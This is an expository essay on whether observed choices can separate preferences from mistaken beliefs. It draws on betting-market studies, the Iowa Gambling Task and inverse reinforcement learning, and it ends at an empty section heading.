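# Why choices under hidden payoffs cannot separate preferences from ignorance, and the same identifiability problem in inverse reinforcement learning

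## Choices, beliefs, preferences and the question of identifiability

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often infer what people want from what they choose. The inference is fairly safe when the chooser knows what each option will bring. When the chooser has to guess, the choice depends on both what the person wants and what the person believes, and an observer sees only the combined effect. An odd choice may come from an unusual taste or from ignorance. Whether the observer could ever find out which is a question of identifiability. In statistics, where the term comes from, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the observer's stated assumptions, would determine its value.

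Bets on horses with little chance of winning lose far more money than bets on favourites, yet people keep making them. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, measured this pattern using records of some 6.4 million starts in American races run between 1992 and 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, while bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. People who bet on longshots may enjoy the gamble enough to accept the losses, or they may not know how rarely such horses win.

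The two explanations fit the bets equally well. If a horse at 100/1 returns $101 on a winning dollar, and bets on it lose 61 cents per dollar on average, its true chance of winning is 0.39/101, or about 1 in 259. Bettors who know this will still bet if a win is worth 259 to them, on a scale where keeping the dollar is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. Bettors who value money at face value will also bet if they believe the horse has 1 chance in 101. The same construction works at any odds, so for simple bets on the winner the two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same observed choices.

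### Wants, beliefs and attitudes to risk

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Its policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which it picks an action in each situation. An observer can learn at most this policy by watching the agent, however long she watches.

Behind the policy, decision theorists usually place utility and subjective belief. Utility is the value the agent puts on an outcome. Subjective beliefs are the probabilities that the agent itself gives to the results of its actions, and these may differ from the true ones. An agent that maximises expected utility weights the utility $u(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$ by its believed probability $p(o \mid a)$ under action $a$, and takes the action with the largest total:

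$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

The shape of the utility function represents the agent's attitude to risk. A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average. A person whose utility curve flattens as the money grows is risk-averse and will prefer a certain $50 to the toss. A person whose curve steepens will prefer the toss, and one whose curve is a straight line is risk-neutral and will be indifferent between the two. Many people also give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so they turn down some gambles they would otherwise accept.

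Liking risk, being wrong about the odds, and exploring because the odds are uncertain are easily confused. A gambler who likes risk has an unusual utility function but may have accurate beliefs, and would keep betting even if he knew the true odds, while a gambler who is wrong about the odds may have no taste for risk. A player can also explore without liking risk or making a mistake. Suppose one slot machine pays $5 on every pull, and another pays either $8 on every pull or nothing on every pull, with equal probability. A risk-neutral player with a single pull should choose the first machine, since the second is worth only $4 on average. With ten pulls, she should try the second machine first. Half the time she will collect $80 from it, and half the time she will lose one pull and collect $45 from the first machine, for an average of $62.50, compared with $50 if she never tries the second.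 An observer who saw only her first pull would see her give up a certain $5 for a gamble worth $4 on average.

Such problems are called multi-armed bandits. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give them as the classic example of "learning by doing", in which an agent's beliefs about its rewards change with every choice. They arise wherever payoffs are hidden, meaning that the agent isn't told what its options yield and has to learn or guess. In the Iowa Gambling Task, an experiment with hidden payoffs, players draw cards from decks of unknown value.

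### Sequences of choices and the inverse problem

Many choices come in sequence, each one altering the situation in which the agent makes the next. The usual description is a Markov decision process, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$(S, A, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and $\mu_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the past matters to what comes next only through the present state. The reward function $R$ is a numerical description of what the agent wants, with a value $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ (Skalse and Abate let it depend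 on the next state too). The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for 8.1 now. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected discounted total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Let $Q(s,a)$ stand for the expected discounted total that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. A perfect agent always takes an action with the highest $Q$. People do not, so researchers often assume softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

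$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent follows its own values. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one half the time when $\beta = 0$, about 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% of the time when $\beta = 5$. In computer science, the randomness usually represents error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists have long used a formula of the same form for an agent that makes no errors but responds in part to temporary circumstances the observer cannot see.

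Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program improves its policy through trial and error, given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its rewards, such as perfect optimality or softmax choice. Without any assumption about the agent's rationality, an observer cannot rule out any reward function.

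How much an error in a reward function matters depends on what the function is used for. One use is prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, and whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Another use is imitating experts. Nobody knows how to write down the reward for cleaning a table, but a robot can learn one from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate remark that for imitation, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator wanted, so long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour.

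That tolerance disappears when the aim is to learn what people value so that a machine can act on it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

### More data and different data

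Some errors in such inferences come merely from having seen too little. Twenty races say almost nothing about the chances of a 100/1 outsider, and a million races pin them down closely. Lack of identifiability is another matter, and no quantity of the same data cures it. School arithmetic has the same structure:

- If $x \times y = 12$, then $x$ and $y$ may be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6, or 1.5 and 8.
- Measuring the 12 more precisely does nothing to choose between them.

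At the racetrack the known product is 1, the value of the dollar kept. A chance of 1/259 times a value of 259 gives 1, and so does a chance of 1/101 times a value of 101. More races would improve the estimate of how often outsiders win, but both explanations would still fit. A quantity is partially identifiable when the data narrow the possibilities without settling on one. If $x$ and $y$ have to be whole numbers, only six pairs remain.

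In practice, the distinction between too little data and the wrong kind is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study illustrated with language models' decisions, jointly estimates beliefs and utilities from choices under uncertainty. A change in beliefs and a compensating change in utilities left the predicted choices almost the same, so at realistic sample sizes the data hardly separated the two. The study does not claim that beliefs and utilities are strictly non-identifiable, but that distinction may make little practical difference to a researcher with a finite budget.

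Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example where the belief is about another person. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part $c$ of a sum $K$, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski works out what hypothetical proposers would offer if each had one of two utility functions and one of three beliefs about the chance of acceptance.

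| What the proposer values | Chance rises from ½ to 1 as the offer nears K/2 | Chance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer nears K/2 | Chance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer nears K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | K/4 | K/2 | K/2 |
| Product of both payoffs | K/2 | K/2 | 2K/3 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. The middle column is the most informative because its proposers share the same beliefs but have different preferences. They put the chance of acceptance at $c/(K-c)$ for offers up to half. The selfish proposer therefore expects $(K-c) \times c/(K-c)$, or $c$, and the fair-minded one expects $c^2$. Both quantities rise until the offer reaches half and fall after it. An observer who saw only even offers could not tell whether they came from generosity or prudence.

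A different kind of data can help. Snowberg and Wolfers used exactas, bets that name the first and second horses in order, because misjudged odds and love of risk imply different prices for them, even when both explain the simple bets. Among 197,551 exactas, the price implied by misjudged odds was closer to the real one in 57.9% of cases. For trifectas, which name the first three horses, it was closer in 71.1%. However, the test assumes that bettors judge the winner first and then the runner-up given that winner. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that if bettors judged the pair as a single event, biased bettors would produce the same prices as risk-lovers.

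Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, studied 36,609 basketball and football games and reached the opposite conclusion, favouring the explanation that bettors prefer lottery-like payoffs. They compared bets on which team would win with bets on whether the favourite would win by more than a margin that bookmakers set to give either side a roughly even chance. Only the bets on which team would win showed the longshot pattern. They reason that both kinds of bet should have shown it if the market had misjudged the teams.

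The disagreement is partly about labels. The preferences that Moskowitz and Vasudevan favour include a tendency to overweight small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers call much the same tendency a misperception, though they grant in a footnote that it could be read as a preference. Even-chance bets would hardly reveal this tendency, whichever label is used.

### Where equivalent explanations part

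Two explanations that predict the same choices in one environment are worth telling apart only if they predict different choices in another. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets aside reward functions that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, such as one that counts in dollars and another that counts in cents. The ambiguity matters when reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watched but to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the coast road is both the prettiest and the fastest, a driver who takes it every morning may love the sea or may be in a hurry. If a faster tunnel opens inland, the two explanations predict different routes. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for the standard behavioural models. They show that the ambiguity does no harm while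 the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will carry over to a new one.

New information can separate explanations in the same way. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Telling her that the noodle shop is closed would give her a reason to change her route only in the second case.

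Real people's preferences are harder to infer from their choices. Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, in *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets*, found that Brazilian bettors expected about R$1.75 back for every R$1 staked, against a regulatory benchmark of R$0.85. Information lowered these expectations by 28 to 37%, but the share of a windfall that people put into betting fell by only 2.1 percentage points. This small response could mean that they bet for fun, and they did name entertainment as one motive. It could also mean that they still saw betting as a good investment, since a cut of that size from R$1.75 leaves an expected return of at least R$1.10.

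The distinction matters most when someone else chooses on the person's behalf. An adviser who knows the true odds should place the 100/1 bet for a client who loves long gambles but talk a misinformed client out of it, even though the two have identical betting records. Governments face a similar decision when they tax gambling. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, asked frequent American sports bettors to predict their returns and compared the answers with their betting accounts. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar wagered. Accounting for this error and a smaller self-control problem, the researchers estimated the optimal corrective tax at 4.97 cents per dollar wagered, compared with a prevailing average of about 2 cents. If the same bettors had made the same bets knowing what they were losing and thinking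 the entertainment worth it, most of the case for the higher tax would disappear.

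## Two explanations for the same card choices

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa designed the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game, to test patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down behind the forehead (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, 1994). These patients kept their intelligence and memory but repeatedly made decisions that harmed them, a problem that existing laboratory tests did not detect. Psychologists have since given the game to many other groups, and *Forgetting phenomena in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Yang, Xie and Wang, 2025) still describes it as widely used.

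### The game

A player sits before four decks that look alike and receives a $2,000 loan of play money. She turns over one card at a time. Every card pays her something, and some also carry a penalty. The experimenter tells her to make as much profit as she can and says she may switch decks at any time. The experimenter does not tell her what the cards pay, when the penalties come, or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

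| First ten cards of each deck | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Cards with a penalty | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Largest single penalty | $350 | $1,250 | $50 | $250 |
| Penalties in all | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Net result | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Two of the decks pay more per card but lose money overall, while the other two pay less but make money. Decks B and D put the whole loss on a single card, while A and C spread it over several. This is hard to work out during play. When Bechara and colleagues asked people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, none could give the net gain or loss from each deck.

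Every player sees the cards in the same order, which makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, print the full schedule of 40 cards per deck. Deck B's penalties fall on cards 9, 14, 21 and 32, and deck D's on cards 10, 20, 29 and 35. After taking eight cards from each deck, a player has made $800 from B, $400 from D, $250 from C and $150 from A. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, argue that choosing a $100 deck early in the game should not count as a bad decision, since a player can judge only from her own experience.

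Players' knowledge also depends on the instructions, which vary. Chiu and Lin quote a 1999 version that warns players that some decks are worse than others and advises them to avoid the worst. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, call this hint critical to good performance. The hint does not identify the bad decks, so the payoffs are still hidden.

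Many people with no brain damage favor deck B. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, found that two groups of 20 students took an average of 27 and 22 of their 100 cards from B, compared with about 14 from A, which loses just as much. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task*, report that 139 of 394 healthy players took at least 65% of their cards from B and D, the decks with rare penalties. Only 54 took that many from C and D, the profitable decks.

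### Two players who choose alike

Suppose a player can choose only between decks B and D. Net of penalties, nine of every ten cards in B pay $100 and the other loses $1,150. In D, nine of every ten pay $50 and the other loses $200. For anyone who doesn't know the order of the cards, each draw from either deck carries a 0.10 chance of the penalty. The true averages are −$25 a card for B and +$25 for D.

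Let both players follow the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 0.1 per dollar. With two options, only the gap between their values matters:

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-0.1\,(V_B - V_D)\right)}.$$

Player 1 is neutral to risk and values money at face value. She is right about deck D but thinks that B's penalty comes on one card in 20, when it really comes on one in ten. Her values are

$$V_B = 0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 1150 = 37.5,$$

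$$V_D = 0.90 \times 50 - 0.10 \times 200 = 25.$$

Player 2 knows the true odds of both decks but cares less about losing than about winning. He multiplies every negative net outcome by 0.342 before adding it in:

$$V_B = 0.90 \times 100 - 0.342 \times 0.10 \times 1150 \approx 50.7,$$

$$V_D = 0.90 \times 50 - 0.342 \times 0.10 \times 200 \approx 38.2.$$

Player 2 values both decks more highly than Player 1 does, but the gap between the decks is 12.5 for both players, so each chooses B about 78% of the time. An observer who watched them draw cards for a year would find no difference between them, as long as neither player's valuations changed.

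Player 2's loss weight is a standard part of the models that psychologists fit to this game. In the model that Steingroever and colleagues tested, a weight of 1 gives losses and gains equal influence, a weight above 1 gives losses more influence, and a weight near 0 means that the player almost ignores losses. A weight below 1 also counts as liking risk. Player 2's utility rises by 0.342 units per dollar below zero and by one unit per dollar above it. A curve that gets steeper in this way is called convex, and it is the shape of a risk-lover's utility. Player 2 would value a coin toss to win or lose $100 at 50 − 17.1, or 32.9, so he would choose it over a certain $30, even though its average payoff is zero.

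### Every combination in between

The two players are only two points on a line. If a player believes that B's penalty has chance $p$ and gives losses weight $w$, the values of the decks are $100(1-p) - 1150wp$ for B and $45 - 20w$ for D. Setting the gap to 12.5 and solving for the weight gives

$$w = \frac{42.5 - 100p}{1150p - 20}.$$

Any belief between about 0.017 and 0.425 can be paired with a positive weight that gives the same 78% choice rate. For example, a belief of 0.075, halfway between the two players', needs a weight of 0.528, which makes the decks worth 46.9 and 34.4. Someone with this belief and weight is partly mistaken and partly fond of risk.

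The line also continues past Player 1. Someone who thinks the penalty comes on one card in 25 would need a weight of 1.48, which means she would dislike losses more than she likes gains. A strong taste for deck B is therefore compatible with liking risk, being indifferent to it, or avoiding it.

Bringing back decks A and C would not separate the two explanations either. If Player 2 knows all four decks, he values A at about 24.3 and C at about 27.1, using the full schedule. Player 1 will match his choices among all four if she thinks penalties average $89 a card on A (the true figure is $125) and $36 a card on C (the true figure is $25). Each extra deck gives the observer another choice rate to explain and another hidden belief.

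### Telling both players the odds

Suppose someone tells both players that each deck's penalty comes on one card in ten, and they believe it. Player 1 lowers her value for B from 37.5 to −25 and leaves D at 25. The gap is now 50 in D's favour, so her rate of choosing B falls from 78% to 0.7%. Player 2 has learned nothing new, so he still chooses B 78% of the time.

| Believed chance of B's penalty | Weight on losses | Chooses B at first | Chooses B knowing the odds |
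|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.48 | 78% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 (Player 1) | 1 | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.075 | 0.528 | 78% | 37% |
| 0.10 (Player 2) | 0.342 | 78% | 78% |

The same announcement therefore distinguishes the players and helps Player 1, who wanted profit all along and can now get it. Steering her away from B without explanation would have had nearly the same effect, but steering Player 2 away would override a preference he holds with full knowledge of the odds. An adviser who can't tell the two apart has good reason to start by informing them, which helps Player 1 and doesn't harm Player 2. The person in the third row is harder to advise, because learning the facts removes only part of her liking for B, and the 37% that remains reflects her own taste and some random error.

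*Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment close to this thought experiment. In it, 100 people played the four-deck game online for small amounts of real money. Half of them could see labels describing the contents of every deck throughout the game. Deck B's label, for example, showed that 90% of its cards won 100 points and 10% lost 1,150. Players with labels took 74% of their cards from the profitable decks, while players without them took 56%.

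The labels did not mention that the cards came in a set order, so the researchers shuffled the decks and repeated the experiment with another 100 people. The figures were almost the same, at 75% and 54%. Since the labels changed only what people knew about the payoffs, much of the appeal of the bad decks must have come from ignorance.

In the last 20 cards of the first experiment, players with labels still took about 21% from the losing decks, so ignorance may not explain all such choices. Some of these players may have resembled Player 2. But fully informed, risk-neutral players would also take 21% from the losing decks if their sensitivity were about 0.027 instead of 0.1, because they would make more errors.

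### Disbelief, exploration and the pleasure of winning

The thought experiment assumes that people believe the announcement. If Player 1 ignores it, she will keep choosing B 78% of the time and look exactly like Player 2. But partial belief can be enough to change her choices. At face value, deck B is worth 100 minus 1,250 times the chance of a penalty, so she will favour D once she puts that chance above 0.06. If she averages her own estimate with the announced one, she will put the chance at 0.075 and choose B only 13% of the time. A large drop in B choices is therefore good evidence of a mistaken belief, even in a sceptical player, but no drop could mean either a real preference or complete distrust.

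Such distrust is common. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people discount written descriptions when they also have experience to rely on, and discount them further when the descriptions seem implausible. People may also fail to absorb a description. In a third experiment, with 540 participants, the researchers varied how many results a deck could produce. Labels raised the choice of good decks by 13 percentage points when each deck had four possible results, but had no detectable effect when each had six and the labels were longer. An experimenter who wanted to be sure the announcement had worked would need to check what the player believed afterwards.

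A player who is still exploring, like the one who tried the uncertain slot machine first, can make the same choices for another reason. Suppose her best guess about B is the correct −$25 a card, but she is so unsure of it that another look at the deck is worth $62.50 to her. B's total value to her is then $37.50, and she too will choose it over D 78% of the time.

Real players do explore. Ligneul (2019), in *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*, divided the choices of 504 people into runs of four cards and found that 11.1% of the runs included all four decks. Randomly shuffling each person's choices reduced the figure to 6.0%. The pattern was most common in the first 20 to 30 cards, and Ligneul explains it with a model that adds a bonus for decks the player has not tried recently, whatever those decks paid.

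Telling an explorer the odds should remove her reason to look, so she will choose the deck less often, as Player 1 will. We cannot tell from the announcement's effect which of them held a false belief, but an adviser hardly needs to know, because information helps both. A more serious problem is that people may keep sampling even when they know the odds. In Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, players with labels still switched decks 23% of the time in the last 20 cards. The researchers suggest that these players were checking that the labels were true, relieving boredom, or deliberately mixing the decks they liked.

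Late choices are better evidence of preference than early ones, since exploration and false beliefs should both fade with experience. If Player 1 took 78 of 100 cards from B, she would meet about eight penalties where she expected four, and should start to doubt her estimate. Player 2 would meet just as many and would not be surprised. But 100 cards may be too few to separate the players this way. When Bull and colleagues let 50 healthy people play for 200 cards, half as many had scores that counted as impaired in the second hundred as in the first. They point out that a poor score can reflect slow learning, an unusual sensitivity to rewards or penalties, or both.

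Some players may enjoy big wins more than most people do. Such a player could know the odds and count losses in full, but find winning $100 on a card so exciting that it feels like $169.40. Deck B is worth 0.9 × 169.4 − 115, or 37.5, to her, and she chooses it 78% of the time both before and after the announcement. Like Player 2, she has unusual tastes and correct beliefs. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* (Ahn, Haines and Zhang, 2017) describes models that allow for something similar. When the exponent in their utility function is greater than 1, a $100 win is worth more than two $50 wins.

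Bull and colleagues note that frequent choices of deck B may indicate either high sensitivity to reward or low sensitivity to punishment. In the softmax model, these can be two descriptions of the same person. If all of Player 2's utilities are multiplied by 2.92, he counts losses at full value and gains at almost three times their value. If his softmax sensitivity is also divided by 2.92, his choice probabilities stay the same in this game and any other, so an adviser doesn't need to decide between the two descriptions.

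Enjoying a win for its own sake is different, because it depends on how the win arrives. Suppose the experimenter deals the first ten cards of a deck as a sealed packet and announces only the total, which is −$250 for B and +$250 for D. The player who loves big wins will take D, because there are no longer any individual wins to enjoy. Player 2, who prefers B only when he judges the cards one at a time, will also take D, because a loss of $250 is worse than a gain even at the reduced weight he gives losses.

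That complicates the advice to leave Player 2 alone. He knows the odds of each card, but he may not have noticed what they add up to over ten cards. If so, he has made a mistake that the original announcement did not correct, and an adviser should show him the totals as well. If he has seen the totals and still prefers to turn over B's cards one at a time, the case for leaving him alone is much stronger, although he is no longer following the experimenter's instruction to make as much profit as possible. But the $2,000 he borrowed is play money, so the penalties cost him nothing, and he might weigh them differently if the money were his own.

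## What experiments with the Iowa Gambling Task have separated

The question of whether choices reflect taste or ignorance first arose with the brain-damaged patients for whom Bechara and colleagues designed the game. Healthy players moved towards the profitable decks as they gained experience, while patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the losing decks to the end. The Iowa researchers called this an insensitivity to future consequences. *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks* (Dai, Kerestes and colleagues, 2015) explains this as meaning that the patients could not build up information from earlier cards, and so could not foresee a deck's long-run value.

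The preference that the phrase suggests, giving little weight to the future (a low discount factor), cannot explain these choices, because the penalty arrives on the same card as the payment. A risk-neutral player who knows the odds and cares only about the next card would still choose deck D, which gains an average of $25 per card, over deck B, which loses an average of $25. The patients may instead have expected too few penalties, which is a matter of belief, or the penalties may not have troubled them much, which is a matter of utility.

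### First impressions and brain damage

In a 1997 experiment, the Iowa group interrupted ten healthy players and six patients at intervals to ask what they knew about the game. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Their choices seem to reflect utility rather than ignorance, but this evidence comes from only three people, and a person can know that a deck is bad without knowing how bad it is.

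Fellows and Farah (2005) found evidence for the other explanation by changing the order of the cards. In the standard order, the losing decks look best at first, and players later have to unlearn that impression. When the penalties in the losing decks appeared within the first few cards instead, patients with ventromedial damage chose about as well as healthy people.

A stable preference should not change when the cards are reordered. Player 2, who knew the odds but gave losses only 0.342 of their full weight, would choose deck B equally often whichever card came first. The patients' recovery therefore suggests that they had trouble revising what they had learned, rather than that they were simply indifferent to losses. Stocco and Fum (2007) place Fellows and Farah among the critics who questioned exactly what was impaired in these patients.

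*Stochastic model predicts evolving preferences in the Iowa gambling task* reproduced the trend seen in clinical groups by changing only the parameter that controls how a simulated player updates its expectations, without giving the player unusual preferences. A learning problem alone could therefore produce the trend. However, a reduced weight on losses can also make a simulated player favour the losing decks, so the simulation cannot show which change the patients had undergone.

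The three patients who could describe the decks correctly but still chose badly are hard to explain. Perhaps the early wins kept driving their choices. If so, they had neither an unusual preference nor a false belief in the ordinary sense, and telling them the odds would not have helped.

### Three models of a player

Psychologists have tried to learn more by fitting models to the sequence of each player's choices. In most of these models, the player puts a value on the card she has just turned over, adjusts her expectation for that deck, and picks the next deck by the softmax rule.

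The oldest widely used version is the Expectancy-Valence model. The value of a card is

$$u_t = (1-W)\,\text{win}_t - W\,\text{loss}_t,$$

where $W$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the player's attention that goes to losses. She then moves her expectation $V_j$ for the chosen deck part of the way towards that value:

$$V_j \leftarrow V_j + \alpha\,(u_t - V_j).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap she closes. Suppose $W$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and her expectation for deck B is 40. A card that pays $100 and costs $1,250 is worth 50 − 625, or −575, to her, so her expectation falls to −21.5. In the last step, the softmax sensitivity on card $t$ is $(t/10)^c$. If $c$ is positive, her choices follow her expectations more closely as the game goes on.

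In this model, $W$ stands for preference and $\alpha$ for learning. A player who learned the true averages would still favour B over D if her $W$ were below one third, meaning she weighted a dollar lost less than half as much as a dollar won.

The PVL-Delta model, which Steingroever and colleagues tested, combines the same learning rule with a different utility function. The player first nets the win against the loss to get $x_t$, and then values the result as

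$$u_t = \begin{cases} x_t^{\,s} & \text{if } x_t \ge 0 \\ -w\,|x_t|^{\,s} & \text{if } x_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the loss weight from the example of the two players, and $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the size of an outcome matters. Both parameters represent preferences. When $s$ is 1, a win of $100 feels twice as good as a win of $50, and when $s$ is 0, all wins feel equally good. The softmax sensitivity is $3^c - 1$ and stays constant throughout the game.

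The exponent can produce a preference for deck B even if the player doesn't neglect losses. If $w$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.5, the player feels the square root of every amount. Deck B is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 33.9, or about 5.6, and deck D is worth 0.9 × 7.07 − 0.1 × 14.1, or about 4.9. Deck B is worth more because its rare loss of $1,150 feels only 3.4 times as large as a win of $100. Either of two preference parameters, $w$ or $s$, can therefore account for the same habit of choosing deck B.

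Haines and colleagues proposed the Outcome-Representation Learning model (ORL) in 2018. Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, set out its equations. The player keeps one running estimate $M_j$ of how much a deck pays and another, $F_j$, of how often it wins:

$$M_j \leftarrow M_j + \alpha_{\pm}\,(x_t - M_j), \qquad F_j \leftarrow F_j + \alpha_{\pm}\,(\operatorname{sgn}(x_t) - F_j).$$

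The sign function gives 1 for a net win, −1 for a net loss and 0 for neither. The learning rate is $\alpha_+$ after a win or a card that breaks even, and $\alpha_-$ after a loss. The player also nudges the win-frequency estimates of the three decks she did not choose in the opposite direction. Finally she adds everything up:

$$V_j = M_j + b_F F_j + b_P H_j.$$

The term $H_j$ records how recently she chose the deck and fades at a rate set by a fifth parameter, $K$. A positive $b_P$ makes her stick with a deck whatever it has paid, and a positive $b_F$ draws her to decks that win often.

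| Model | Preference | Learning | Habit or consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy-Valence | $W$ (attention to losses) | $\alpha$ | $c$ |
| PVL-Delta | $w$ (weight on losses), $s$ (sensitivity to size) | $\alpha$ | $c$ |
| ORL | perhaps $b_F$ (pull of frequent wins) | $\alpha_+$, $\alpha_-$ | $b_P$, $K$ |

It is unclear where $b_F$ belongs in the table, because a player might enjoy winning often or might count wins as an easy way to judge a deck. Habit can also be mistaken for preference. In some earlier models, a deck's value fades while the player does not choose it. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013) point out in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* that a single term in those models then represents both sticking with a deck and believing it is the best.

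PVL-Delta has a loss weight and one learning rate, while ORL has two learning rates and no loss weight. A researcher's choice of model therefore partly determines in advance whether a player who responds little to penalties will appear to have an unusual preference or a learning problem.

### Learning slowly from losses or minding them less

The two descriptions can match exactly. Consider a learner who values every dollar equally but updates at a lower rate after a net loss than after a net gain. A deck brings her a net gain $G$ with probability $1-p$ and a net loss of size $L$ with probability $p$. After many draws, her average expectation settles at the point where the upward and downward corrections cancel:

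$$(1-p)\,\alpha_+\,(G - V) = p\,\alpha_-\,(L + V).$$

Writing $r$ for the ratio $\alpha_-/\alpha_+$ and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{(1-p)\,G - r\,p\,L}{(1-p) + r\,p}.$$

Decks B and D both bring a net loss on one card in ten, so

$$V_B = \frac{90 - 115r}{0.9 + 0.1r}, \qquad V_D = \frac{45 - 20r}{0.9 + 0.1r}.$$

An informed player with loss weight $w$ values decks B and D at $90 - 115w$ and $45 - 20w$. These are the learner's numerators with $w$ in place of $r$. Her two denominators are equal, so she ranks the decks as he does when $r = w$. Each player is indifferent when the ratio or weight is 9/19, or about 0.474, and prefers B below that value and D above it.

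With a ratio of 0.342, the learner's expectations average 54.2 for B and 40.8 for D. With those expectations and a softmax sensitivity of 0.093, she would choose B 78% of the time, as Player 2 does. But she has no preference for risk, and she overestimates deck B by $79 a card. If she knew the true odds, she would want to switch to D.

The match depends on the two decks having losses equally often. Half the cards in deck A bring a net loss, so its denominator is $0.5 + 0.5r$, and the learner values it at 36.3, not far below D. Player 2 values A at 24.3 and D at 38.2. If the experimenter offered only A and D, the learner would take A about 40% of the time and Player 2 about 20%. An observer could use this difference to tell them apart if she already knew that one of the two descriptions was correct. Otherwise, she could not rule out that Player 2 had a mistaken belief about deck A, which could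 raise his rate to 40%.

Choices on the early cards also help tell the two players apart. Player 2 already knows the odds and chooses B over D 78% of the time from the first card. Suppose the learner starts with expectations of zero, learning rates of 0.1 after gains and 0.0342 after losses, and a sensitivity of 0.1. She has no preference at first. After eight cards from each deck, she values B at 57 and D at 28, and would choose B about 95% of the time. The penalty on B's ninth card then cuts her value for B to 16 and her chance of choosing it to 22%, while Player 2's chance stays at 78%.

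Two people who are both still learning are much harder to distinguish. A third player might learn at a rate of 0.1 from gains and losses alike but give losses a weight of 0.342. Until the first penalty, her expectations are identical to the slow learner's. The penalty then lowers her value for B to 12 and her chance of choosing it to 16%, compared with 16 and 22% for the slow learner. A researcher would need to watch several hundred players of each kind at this point in the game to detect the difference reliably. One player's record cannot provide enough data, because deck B has only four penalties in its 40 cards.

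### Testing the fitted models

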